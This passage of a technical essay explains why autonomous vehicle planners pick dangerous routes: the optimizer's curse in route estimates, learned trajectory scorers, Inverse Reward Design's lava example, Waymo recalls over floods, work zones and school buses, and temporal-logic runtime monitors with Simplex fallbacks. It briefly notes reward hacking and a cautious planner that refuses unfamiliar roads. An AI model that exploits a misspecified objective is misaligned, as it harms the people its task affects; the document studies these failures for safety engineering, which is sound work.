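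A wrong outcome can also have two causes. If a keepout zone is missing from the map and the pose estimate is 6 m off, correcting only one error may leave the robot in the forbidden area, so the engineer should also try correcting both together before blaming the objective. These corrections require ground truth about the run, which the vehicle doesn't have while driving. Residual tests, which look for disagreement among the vehicle's measurements, can sometimes point to a wrong pose or map during the run.

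### Why a search finds the errors

Errors in cost estimates matter more when a planner compares many options and chooses the one with the lowest estimated cost, because that option is more likely than the others to have an estimate that is too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

The proof is short; *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives it for values, and for costs the signs turn round. Let cᵢ be the true cost of route i and eᵢ its estimate, and suppose that the errors average zero on every route. Let k be the route with the lowest estimate and m the route with the lowest true cost. Then

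c_k − e_k ≥ c_k − e_m ≥ c_m − e_m

The first step holds because e_k is at most e_m, and the second because c_k is at least c_m. The right-hand side averages zero, so on average the chosen route costs at least as much as its estimate, and strictly more if there is some chance of choosing the wrong route.

Suppose a planner compares 20 routes that each truly take 30 minutes, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The lowest of 20 such draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning estimate averages

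30 − 1.87 × 3 ≈ 24.4 minutes

On average, the van arrives 5.6 minutes later than predicted, although none of the 20 estimates is biased. The chance that the winning estimate is not too low is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The gap grows with the number of options. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, give 0.56 standard deviations for two equal options and 1.54 for ten, which here means winning estimates of 28.3 and 25.4 minutes. The gap shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their three-option example, the gap is 0.85 standard deviations when all three are equally good. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction gives 0.54, replacing the original article's 0.22.

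Correlated errors change the result. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error consists of a part common to all the routes and a part of its own. The common part moves all the estimates together, so it has no influence on which route wins, and the formula becomes

expected winning estimate = 30 − 5.6 × √(1 − ρ)

At ρ = 0.5 this gives 26.0 minutes, at ρ = 0.9 it gives 28.2, and at ρ = 1 the effect disappears. But every estimate still contains the shared error. If rain adds 10 minutes to every route and the planner doesn't account for it, all 20 estimates are 10 minutes too low, and comparing the routes won't reveal the error.

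Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to separate the two kinds of error in records of 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects. They attribute only about 24% of the $2.77 billion in cost overruns to a general tendency to estimate too low, and the rest to selecting the lowest estimate. This suggests that a planner whose estimates are right on average can still be badly wrong about the routes it chooses, although the split depends on their statistical model and the data cover construction costs rather than route times.

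An omitted danger has a similar effect, because it makes one option look better than it is. Suppose the map leaves out 3 minutes of delay on one of the 20 routes, so that its estimate averages 27 minutes instead of 30. The planner now picks that route about 23% of the time instead of 5%. If the map leaves out 6 minutes, the planner picks it about 56% of the time. A tester who samples routes at random would test that route in only 5% of trials, and would underestimate how often the omission causes trouble in service.

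Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as uncertain and combining it with prior knowledge. If true route times are normally distributed around 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation, then an estimate of 24.4 should be moved halfway back to the mean, to 27.2. When all the estimates are equally reliable, this corrects the forecast without changing which route is chosen. Less reliable estimates, such as those for roads that nobody has surveyed for a year, are moved further towards the mean, which may change the choice. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the assumed distribution.

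Another remedy is to choose a route with one set of estimates and predict its travel time with a second set whose errors are independent of the first. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the second estimate of the chosen route is unbiased. In the example, it would average 30 minutes, the correct figure. But a second estimate computed from the same map isn't independent, and it would repeat the first one's error if the map omitted a flood.

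### Learned planners and their own scores

Many learned planners also search over candidate trajectories. One network proposes the candidates, another, called the scorer, predicts how good each one is, and the vehicle follows the one with the highest prediction. Engineers train the scorer to imitate a rule-based measure of driving quality, such as the PDM score. The scorer's prediction is an internal success signal that omits whatever the measure leaves out and adds the scorer's own errors in imitating it.

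*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a scorer has more candidates to choose from. For each of six planners, it added 960 candidates to the 64 top-ranked ones and graded the results offline with the actual PDM score. The score of the best candidate in the pool rose by 0.22 to 1.47 points, but the score of the candidate that a single scorer selected fell by 1.49 to 1.89 points.

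The optimizer's curse predicts that a chosen option will disappoint, but a larger pool leads to a worse choice only if the added candidates are poorer on average or the scorer's errors on them are larger. Both are plausible for trajectories unlike those in the scorer's training data. According to *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), a competent planner produces few borderline trajectories, so a scorer trained on its output sees few plans that only just fail. Adding synthetic borderline trajectories to the training data improved driving performance. The boundary between success and failure can be very sharp. In one scene that Rao and colleagues examined, two requests for endpoints 5 cm apart produced trajectories with PDM scores of 100 and 0.

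In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they used scorers to guide a search for new trajectories. Scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories did well in the usual ranking tests, but searching with them gave worse results than not searching. Search improved all seven planners they tried when they used a scorer trained on freely generated trajectories and penalised candidates that strayed far from the planner's original proposal. So a search over learned scores can help if it stays where the scores are accurate, but a good ranking result doesn't show where that is.

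A second scorer helps too. When Rao and colleagues let two scorers choose jointly from the enlarged pools, the selected trajectories scored 1.45 to 2.34 points higher than with one scorer, which roughly offset the drop caused by the extra candidates. But two scorers can make the same mistake. Of 198 scenes in which a planner's original plan scored zero, the full system repaired about 102 per run, but it also caused about 41 new zeros in other scenes. In 118 scenes it lowered the score by more than 20 points.

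All those results use the benchmark's formula as the ground truth. Wang and colleagues tested how well that formula predicts what happens when a simulated car drives. They collected published results for eight methods on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car drives whole routes and other traffic reacts. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical order). One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best safety sub-scores of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. NAVSIM's collision sub-score alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with Bench2Drive's driving score, though with eight methods, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

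A planner's score can also match a benchmark's because the two use similar formulas. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, selects its plans with a function that closely resembles the benchmark's metric. If both lack a term for floods, neither will penalize driving into one. Results from HUGSIM, another simulator, need careful reading because, according to *TerraTransfer++* (2026), its standard score grades the planned trajectory, not the path that the car drove.

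A plan can resemble human driving and still be bad. In HUGSIM runs of a driving model named VaVAM, *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path than plans from completed runs, with a median distance of 1.2 m compared with 2.0 m.

A more direct test would compare the score a planner gave its plan for each drive with what then happened. For instance, it could measure the share of drives with a predicted score above 95 that ended in a collision or at a closed road. No developer of a learned planner appears to have published such a false success rate for real roads.

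### The lava that the reward never mentioned

Correcting a planner's estimates doesn't help when its objective has no term for the danger. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete definition of it.

In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly, and expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward (a cost with the sign reversed) that favours progress and discourages driving on grass. The robot then reaches lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value or none, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through the lava.

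The method assumes that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind. Let w be a possible intended reward, written as a list of weights on features such as distance, grass and lava. Let φ̃ be the average total of each feature when the robot follows Alice's written reward in her training environment. Then

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

where β is larger the better Alice is assumed to be at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives a probability for each possible intended reward:

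P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing Alice's reward, and Z(w) sums the exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each one, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero on every path there. The lava weight is multiplied by that zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about the lava weight. The indistinguishability argument therefore applies to the designer too. A reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour in a world without lava, so the robot can't tell from Alice's choice which one she meant.

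The robot then plans cautiously by sampling several possible rewards and picking the path whose worst result across them is best. At the creek, suppose that each minute subtracts 1 point and that the weight on a flooded segment is equally likely to be +10, 0 or −10.

| Route | Weight +10 | Weight 0 | Weight −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, 6 minutes | 4 | −6 | −16 | −6 | −16 |
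| Bridge, 9 minutes | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A planner that maximises the average takes the crossing because the possible bonus and penalty cancel out, while one that maximises the worst case takes the bridge. The comparison also needs a reference point, which in this table is the dry road of the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that moving a feature's zero point can change the choice made by worst-case planning, but not by planning for the average. Of the reference points they tried, the feature totals from training worked best.

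The experiments tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a ready-made feature for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received only 50 raw numbers per cell, with no built-in lava detector. In both settings, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the robot reasoned about it.

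In one experiment, robots had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed its success signal literally could head for the lava if it was closer than the target, while a cautious robot went to the target, on which both sensors agreed.

A cautious robot using Inverse Reward Design avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that are good, so a robotaxi might refuse to use a newly built road. The inference also requires repeated planning, which is slow in a complicated environment. The experiments assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features, and if no such sum comes close to what the designer meant, the method can't find the intended reward. The most important limit is that something in the robot's inputs has to mark the danger as unfamiliar. If the road graph lists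 the flooded crossing as an ordinary dry road, its flood feature is zero and the cautious planner drives in as well. The method can therefore help when the reward is missing a term, but not when the map or the pose is wrong.

Later work tries to reduce the excess caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves suggested using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer, and *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) takes up that idea by inferring the user's unstated goals and asking the user questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards that both the learned models and the human raters are uncertain about, without trying to recover the intended reward exactly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the underlying problem "specification uncertainty", in which designers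 may know what they want but, with little time to write it down, can't be sure which formula expresses it. Asking a remote operator is practical for a robotaxi only if the car can wait safely for the answer.

### Is it only poor perception?

Better cameras and detectors would largely eliminate failures caused by a wrong pose. They would also eliminate those caused by a wrong map if the vehicle can sense the danger in time and update its route. In both cases, the new sensor's readings have to differ between the safe and the dangerous world. For example, a higher-resolution camera can't distinguish two aisles that look identical unless it can pick up a detail that differs between them.

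A success signal can favor the wrong plan even when the system has detected the danger. In the PDM score, a plan that narrowly misses another car at speed has TTC 0 but full marks for comfort and progress, so it scores 7/12, or 58. A plan that brakes hard and stops has TTC 1 but comfort 0 and progress 0, so it scores 5/12, or 42. The TTC term correctly penalizes the near miss, but that plan still ranks higher overall. A scorer that imitated the formula perfectly would rank the plans the same way, and a better camera would only make it do so more consistently. The finite flood penalty on the creek crossing fails in the same way when a traffic jam on the bridge route outweighs it.

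Perfect information about where objects are doesn't make up for weaker decisions about what to do. In the NAVSIM comparison by Xu and colleagues, PDM-Closed scores 94.6 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, even though it receives the true positions of surrounding objects. The learned planners, which work from sensor data, all score 97.9 or more.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) shows the reverse case, in which decisions improve while the learned planner stays the same. The system adds a layer that generates alternative trajectories, rejects those that come too close to the predicted positions of other road users, and limits speed according to the distance ahead. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and average route completion rose from 56% to 72%, with no newly trained network. Some of the remaining 97 collisions may well be due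 to poor perception. To find out how many, a tester could rerun the routes while giving the planner the true positions of all objects. Preventing any collision that still happens would require changing the objective or the decision rules, whatever sensors the car has.

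## What recent robotaxi cases show

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that its cars had driven into floodwater, through freeway work zones and past stopped school buses. In several of these cases, the car had detected the danger beforehand.

The best evidence is the recall report that a manufacturer sends to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which records the defect and the dates. Waymo can carry out a recall without taking cars off the road, because it owns its fleet and can send the cars new software or new limits on where they drive. Waymo writes the reports itself, and it left the "Description of the cause" field blank in those on floods, work zones and school buses, so readers have to infer the cause from the chronology and the remedy. Waymo also disclosed no route costs, remaining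 distances or completion flags, so any claim that a planner recorded progress during one of these failures is an inference from how the car moved.

### A flooded lane in San Antonio

According to Waymo's two-sentence account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April 2026 an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that the road was in San Antonio, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* reports that the flood swept the car away. Waymo doesn't state who noticed what had happened, but it restricted its service the same day, so its staff probably knew within hours.

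The best explanation is that the system detected the danger but gave more weight to other factors. The car slowed down, so the detection affected its decision, but not enough to make it stop. Waymo describes the defect similarly, saying that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" for a lane that may be impassable. Late detection is a weaker explanation because a car that has already slowed needs less distance to stop.

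Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs such things, but a simple model separates the possibilities. Let q be the probability, in the planner's estimate, that the water is impassable. Let P be the penalty for driving into impassable water, and H the cost of the best alternative, such as stopping in the lane. A planner that minimises expected cost drives in when

q × P < H

Suppose H is 6. If the penalty P is 10 and the detector's probability q is 0.5, qP is 5 and the car drives in. If q had been 1, qP would have been 10 and the car would have stopped, so a better detector would fix this planner. If P is 5, the car drives in even when q is 1, and the fix has to be a higher penalty or an outright ban. An engineer with the log could find out which fix the planner needs by replaying the run with q set to 1.

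The word "potentially" in Waymo's account suggests that q was below 1. The limitation to faster roads suggests that H mattered too, because a car that stops in a 40 mph lane risks being hit from behind, but neither detail proves it. The planner probably recorded a shrinking distance to its destination as the car rolled into the water, though this too is an inference.

Waymo's interim fix does not change that decision. From 20 April, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which they are designed to drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. In the creek example, this is like deleting the edge through the crossing whenever heavy rain is likely. The fix protects cars from floods that someone expected, but a car that meets an unexpected flood may still slow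 down and drive in.

All 3,791 cars in the recall had the limits on the day of the event. But in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have been slower roads, which the limits weren't designed to cover.

The public record still does not describe the final remedy. Waymo decided on the recall on 24 April and reported that it was developing a remedy. In its 11 May letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report. No such report appears to be public as of late November 2026.

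### Thirteen entries into freeway work zones

Press accounts of Waymo's work-zone recall give different dates, partly because Waymo decided on it, filed it and amended it on separate days. The amended report of 2 July, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives this sequence:

- 11 April 2026: one car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone.
- 19 April: five more cars do the same in Phoenix.
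- 20 April: a Waymo safety committee begins reviewing these events. It restricts freeway driving until the company has improved how it learns of closures and responds to them.
- 18 May: seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area enter freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that close the adjacent lane.
- 19 May: the committee restricts freeway driving again.
- 8 June: Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 cars.
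- 16 to 29 June: Waymo installs new software on all of them. Freeway driving resumes from 25 June.

The Washington Times (2026) gives the same dates for the entries. NHTSA received the first version of the report on 17 June. That version has the same chronology but describes the remedy as still to come, although Waymo had begun installing it on 16 June. The total of 13 is a minimum, because Waymo writes that its committee considered "these and other events".

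The six Phoenix entries look like the result of both an outdated map and a failure to read the signs. Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. The work zones were planned in advance, so someone knew about the closures before the cars set out, and a car with the closure on its map wouldn't have needed the sign.

For the Bay Area entries, Waymo gives two causes joined by "and/or": the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or they failed to recognise the work zone. These are different faults, but the flood model shows why even Waymo's engineers might struggle to separate them. Let q now be the probability that the lane is closed, P the penalty for entering a closed lane, and H the cost of staying beside the other hazard, such as a lorry that is merging. If q = 0.3, P = 20 and H = 8, then q × P is 6 and the car goes through the cones. Any one of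 three changes would have kept it out:

- a detector that puts q above 0.4
- a penalty above about 27
- a cost below 6 for staying near the lorry

Either change alone prevents the entry, so a successful replay with one of them doesn't prove that the fault it fixes was the only one. The remedy addresses both causes and adds some protection for cars that enter anyway.

| Part of the remedy | What it addresses |
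|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway work zones | A zone that the car fails to recognise |
| Work zones rank above other freeway hazards | A detected zone that other costs outweigh |
| Operational changes to identify planned work zones | An out-of-date map |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a work zone | Harm after an entry |
| More capacity for remote staff to help inside a zone | Harm after an entry |

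The defect in the fourth row was both entering and then driving "at speed". Once past the cones, a car has an open lane with little traffic, which a planner that rewards smooth progress could rate highly. That Waymo's planner did so is an inference, but it is consistent with a passenger's account. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars with his fiancée, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, that police were in the distance, and that the car "sped up". Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. The people in that car and the police recognised the failure while it was happening. The recall report doesn't state how Waymo learned of the 13 entries.

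All 13 entries took place on three dates. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so the seven entries on 18 May are weaker evidence of a frequent fault than seven on separate days and roads would be. They do suggest that the first entry that day didn't produce a warning in time for the last. A program that compares each car's position with a list of planned closures could supply such a warning.

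The software remedy reached the last car 42 days after the Bay Area entries. About four months later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway service nationwide.

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, and it was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covers 4,488 cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The June software may have prevented many entries into closed lanes, but it didn't prevent them all.

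### School buses with the stop arm out

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for such buses, but some then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the clearest explanation of a cause in any of the three recalls. Waymo's driving system has features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

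In this case, the car detected the danger, but another goal outweighed it. The feature that made the car move had been in the software for some time, and the fault appeared only when the predictions feeding it changed. Testing the new predictions on their own might well have shown an improvement. To find the fault, a tester would have had to run the whole encounter, from the first sight of the bus until the stop arm folded in, and repeat it after each release. Moving off probably improved the car's internal signals, because it ended the supposed obstruction and let the car make progress on its route, though this is also an inference.

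Waymo traces the fault to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. The police issued no citation. Waymo found the event through "field monitoring" but doesn't explain how the monitoring works. In October its engineers were studying a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and that analysis led them to the fault. Waymo identified the September event as the first known example only afterwards. The rise in the rate was therefore more useful than any one event, and it was visible only because Waymo was counting passes from the cars' actual behaviour on the road.

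People outside the company noticed too. In September the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving round a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October, cites a media report of an event in Atlanta on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, close to students who were getting off. This may be the event that Waymo's monitoring found, since the dates match, but Waymo names no city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph rather than stopping.

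Waymo decided on an urgent software change on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, completing the repair 56 days after the first known event. The new software no longer moves a car out of another vehicle's way when the car must stay stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, the last from 14 November, and of no collisions. In December it called its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

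On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. They wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were out.

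This failure had a different cause from the one in the recall. The car had stopped correctly, but a person gave it the wrong input. Waymo's recall covers one software mechanism, whereas a school district counts every car that passes a bus, so Waymo could have completely repaired that mechanism while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced that it was examining whether the remedy had been adequate on 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

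The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents happened after the repair, because Waymo's cars had driven for about two months with the fault and for up to a year after the repair. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is evidence of improvement, especially where buses have cameras that record passing cars, as the Austin bus did. But schools are closed for part of that period, and the citation count would miss any car that passed a bus without being cited.

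### Police scenes and other operators

A car can be wrong to enter a road that is physically open. According to press accounts, which disagree on the day, a Waymo car in Los Angeles in late 2025 avoided a blocked street and turned into an open one next to where police were making an arrest. Waymo doesn't appear to have filed a recall over the event, so there is no official chronology of what the car detected, when the company noticed or how long any repair took.

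The most plausible cause is that the planner's objective had no term for keeping away from a police scene. The police needed traffic to avoid the whole scene, including the open street. If the planner treats each street as either blocked or open, the car chose correctly by that standard, and it may have counted the turn as progress, though both points are inferences. The car may also have failed to recognise the arrest. Replaying the incident with the scene correctly labelled would distinguish between the two causes.

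The second of Waymo's November 2026 recalls also involved police. A car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. While the officer is hidden, the camera image may look the same as that of an intersection with no officer. The planner can then distinguish the two only if it has stored the officer's last instruction from a few seconds earlier. Waymo hasn't published enough to show whether its software discarded the instruction or gave it too little weight.

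Most of the recorded cases involve Waymo, partly because it has by far the largest fleet in the United States, but other companies' cars have had such failures too. In August 2025 a car from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, reportedly fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. The outcome resembles Waymo's work-zone entries, but the cause may be different. The pit may have been missing from the map, the sensors may have failed to detect it, or the car's estimate of its own position may have been wrong. No public technical account appears to establish the cause. In the best-known American case outside Waymo, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. That case concerns what a car does after a collision, not how it chooses a route.

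### Frequency, near misses and the safety record

Each of the three recall reports lists the "estimated percentage with defect" as 100%. This means every recalled car had the faulty software or operating limits. The figure doesn't measure how often a car would drive into a flood.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of opportunities to fail. The 13 work-zone entries could come from 20 encounters with closed lanes or from 20,000, and the recall report doesn't give the number. For school buses, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and how the company first learned of each incident. Waymo doesn't appear to have published its answers. NHTSA opened the investigation on the basis of one media report, and judged earlier incidents likely because the fleet was driving about two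 million miles a week.

The known cases are a biased sample of failures. The Austin bus had cameras designed to record vehicles that pass it, and the Bay Area car had a frightened passenger. An empty car that drives through an unstaffed closure at night might go unnoticed, and if its planner records a normal trip, the failure may never be counted. Some kinds of failure may look rare only because few people are in a position to notice them.

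Successful interventions are even harder to find. If a Waymo car stopped at the edge of a flood the day after the San Antonio event, or a remote worker kept one out of a work zone, Waymo had no reason to include it in a recall report. So the reports can't show what share of dangerous situations Waymo's checks catch. A system that catches 99% of them could produce the same filing as one that catches half, if the first system encountered fifty times as many.

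These failures occurred amid a large amount of driving. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides more than half a million trips a week, and its data from 170 million driverless miles put it at 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. According to Potter, the company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human-driven vehicles. These are Waymo's own figures, but differences that large would be hard to explain by small counting errors. Human drivers also make some of the same mistakes, and five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus in Austin that January morning weren't Waymo's.

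However, crash rates don't measure the outcome at issue in the recalls. A car that drives the length of a closed lane without hitting anyone adds crash-free miles to the company's total. The April and May work-zone entries would count as crash-free, since Waymo's report on them mentions no collision.

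## Checking each command against written task rules

A program can check whether a car has broken a task rule only if the rule is written in a form the program can test. "Don't go through the work zone" isn't precise enough, because it doesn't specify where the zone begins or whether a brief entry counts.

### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes how these statements are built. The simplest is a threshold, which requires a number computed from the robot's state to be at least zero. "And" and "not" combine thresholds, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. F ("eventually") requires a condition to hold at some moment in a time window, and G ("always")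 requires it to hold at every moment in the window. U ("until") requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another does.

Suppose a delivery robot has 40 seconds to call at a parcel locker and reach a customer's gate. It must stay out of a circular work zone with a radius of 5 m, and it must not run out of battery. Four numbers, all in metres, cover the task:

- a = 2 − distance to the locker
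- b = 2 − distance to the gate
- c = distance to the centre of the work zone − 5
- r = distance that the battery can still cover

The written task is then

φ = F(a ≥ 0) ∧ F(b ≥ 0) ∧ G(c ≥ 0) ∧ G(r ≥ 0)

where ∧ means "and" and every operator covers the window from 0 to 40 seconds.

This formula would have caught the simulated TurtleBot that ended its tour at the first waypoint, because the robot never visited the others. But it accepts a robot that visits the gate before the locker. If the order matters, the engineer has to add ¬(b ≥ 0) U (a ≥ 0), meaning "not at the gate until it has been at the locker". The formula also accepts a robot that rolls past the gate without stopping.

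A small slip in a formula can change what it forbids. Tumova and colleagues give an example formula meant to keep a robot off an epoxy floor, but it contains "¬G epoxy". By their own definitions, this forbids only staying on the epoxy for the whole run, so a robot could cross the floor repeatedly and still comply. The intended rule is "G ¬epoxy". An engineer can catch such slips by testing each formula on a few trajectories that should violate it.

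### The margin by which a rule holds

A robot that clears the work zone by a centimetre and one that clears it by 10 m both satisfy the rule. Robustness is a number that separates them. It is positive when the formula holds and negative when the robot breaks it, and its size is the margin. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a tool for computing robustness while a robot is running, traces the idea to Fainekos and Pappas. The definitions, written ρ, are short:

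- ρ of a threshold is the number itself
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ and ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- ρ(F φ) = the largest value of ρ(φ) in the window
- ρ(G φ) = the smallest value of ρ(φ) in the window

Put the locker at (6, 8), the gate at (24, 0) and the centre of the zone at (12, 0), and give the robot 34 m of range. A run with a sample every 10 seconds might look like this:

| Time (s) | Position (m) | a (locker) | b (gate) | c (zone) | r (range) |
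|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −8.0 | −22.0 | 7.0 | 34.0 |
| 10 | (6, 7.5) | 1.5 | −17.5 | 4.6 | 24.4 |
| 20 | (12, 6) | −4.3 | −11.4 | 1.0 | 18.2 |
| 30 | (20, 6) | −12.1 | −5.2 | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| 40 | (24, 0.8) | −17.4 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

"Eventually" takes the largest value in a column, which gives 1.5 for the locker and 1.2 for the gate. "Always" takes the smallest, which gives 1.0 for the zone and 3.6 for the range. The smallest of these four is 1.0, so the robot completed the task with a margin of 1 m, and the work zone was the tightest constraint.

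If the robot had cut through (12, 3) at 20 seconds instead, c would have been −2. The robot would still have reached the locker and the gate with 1.8 m of range left, but the robustness of the whole task would have been −2. Unlike in a weighted sum of costs, a good result on one rule can't make up for breaking another.

The margin also shows how large a position error can be without changing the verdict. If the robustness is 1.0 m, the real robot also kept the location rules as long as its pose estimate was never more than 1 m off. This guarantee doesn't cover larger errors like the one in the warehouse. Taking the smallest value makes sense only if the values are comparable. If the budget were in minutes, the designer would first have to decide how many metres to treat as equal to one minute.

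A monitor checks the planner during operation, so it has to judge the run before the table is complete. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) defines robustness for such partial records. After 20 seconds, the gate's best value is −11.4, but it can still rise. The zone's worst value is 1.0 and can only fall, so the final robustness can't exceed 1.0. If the robot entered the zone, the monitor could report a failure immediately. But if the robot has only 10 m of range left after those 20 seconds, it can't reach the gate, which is 13.4 m away. The task can no longer succeed, although the robot hasn't yet broken any rule. To warn of this failure in time, the monitor has to predict whether the robot can still reach the gate.

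### A simple controller behind a complex one

A monitor also needs a fallback for when it rejects a command. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally controls the system while a simple, verified controller stands by. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches to the simple controller when the complex one's actions could become unsafe, and may switch back once the system is safe and stable. The complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system for preventing collisions with the ground, in which the simple controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

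The arrangement appeals to people who want to use learned planners because nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test for switching, which checks whether the system would stay safe if the complex controller acted for one more control interval and the simple one then took over. The safety guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module both work correctly, and it covers only the kind of safety that the engineers wrote into the test.

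For road vehicles, these checks usually cover collisions. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the switching logic computes where the car could be in the next moments and where another vehicle could be if it kept its speed and direction, but neither result shows whether a lane is closed.

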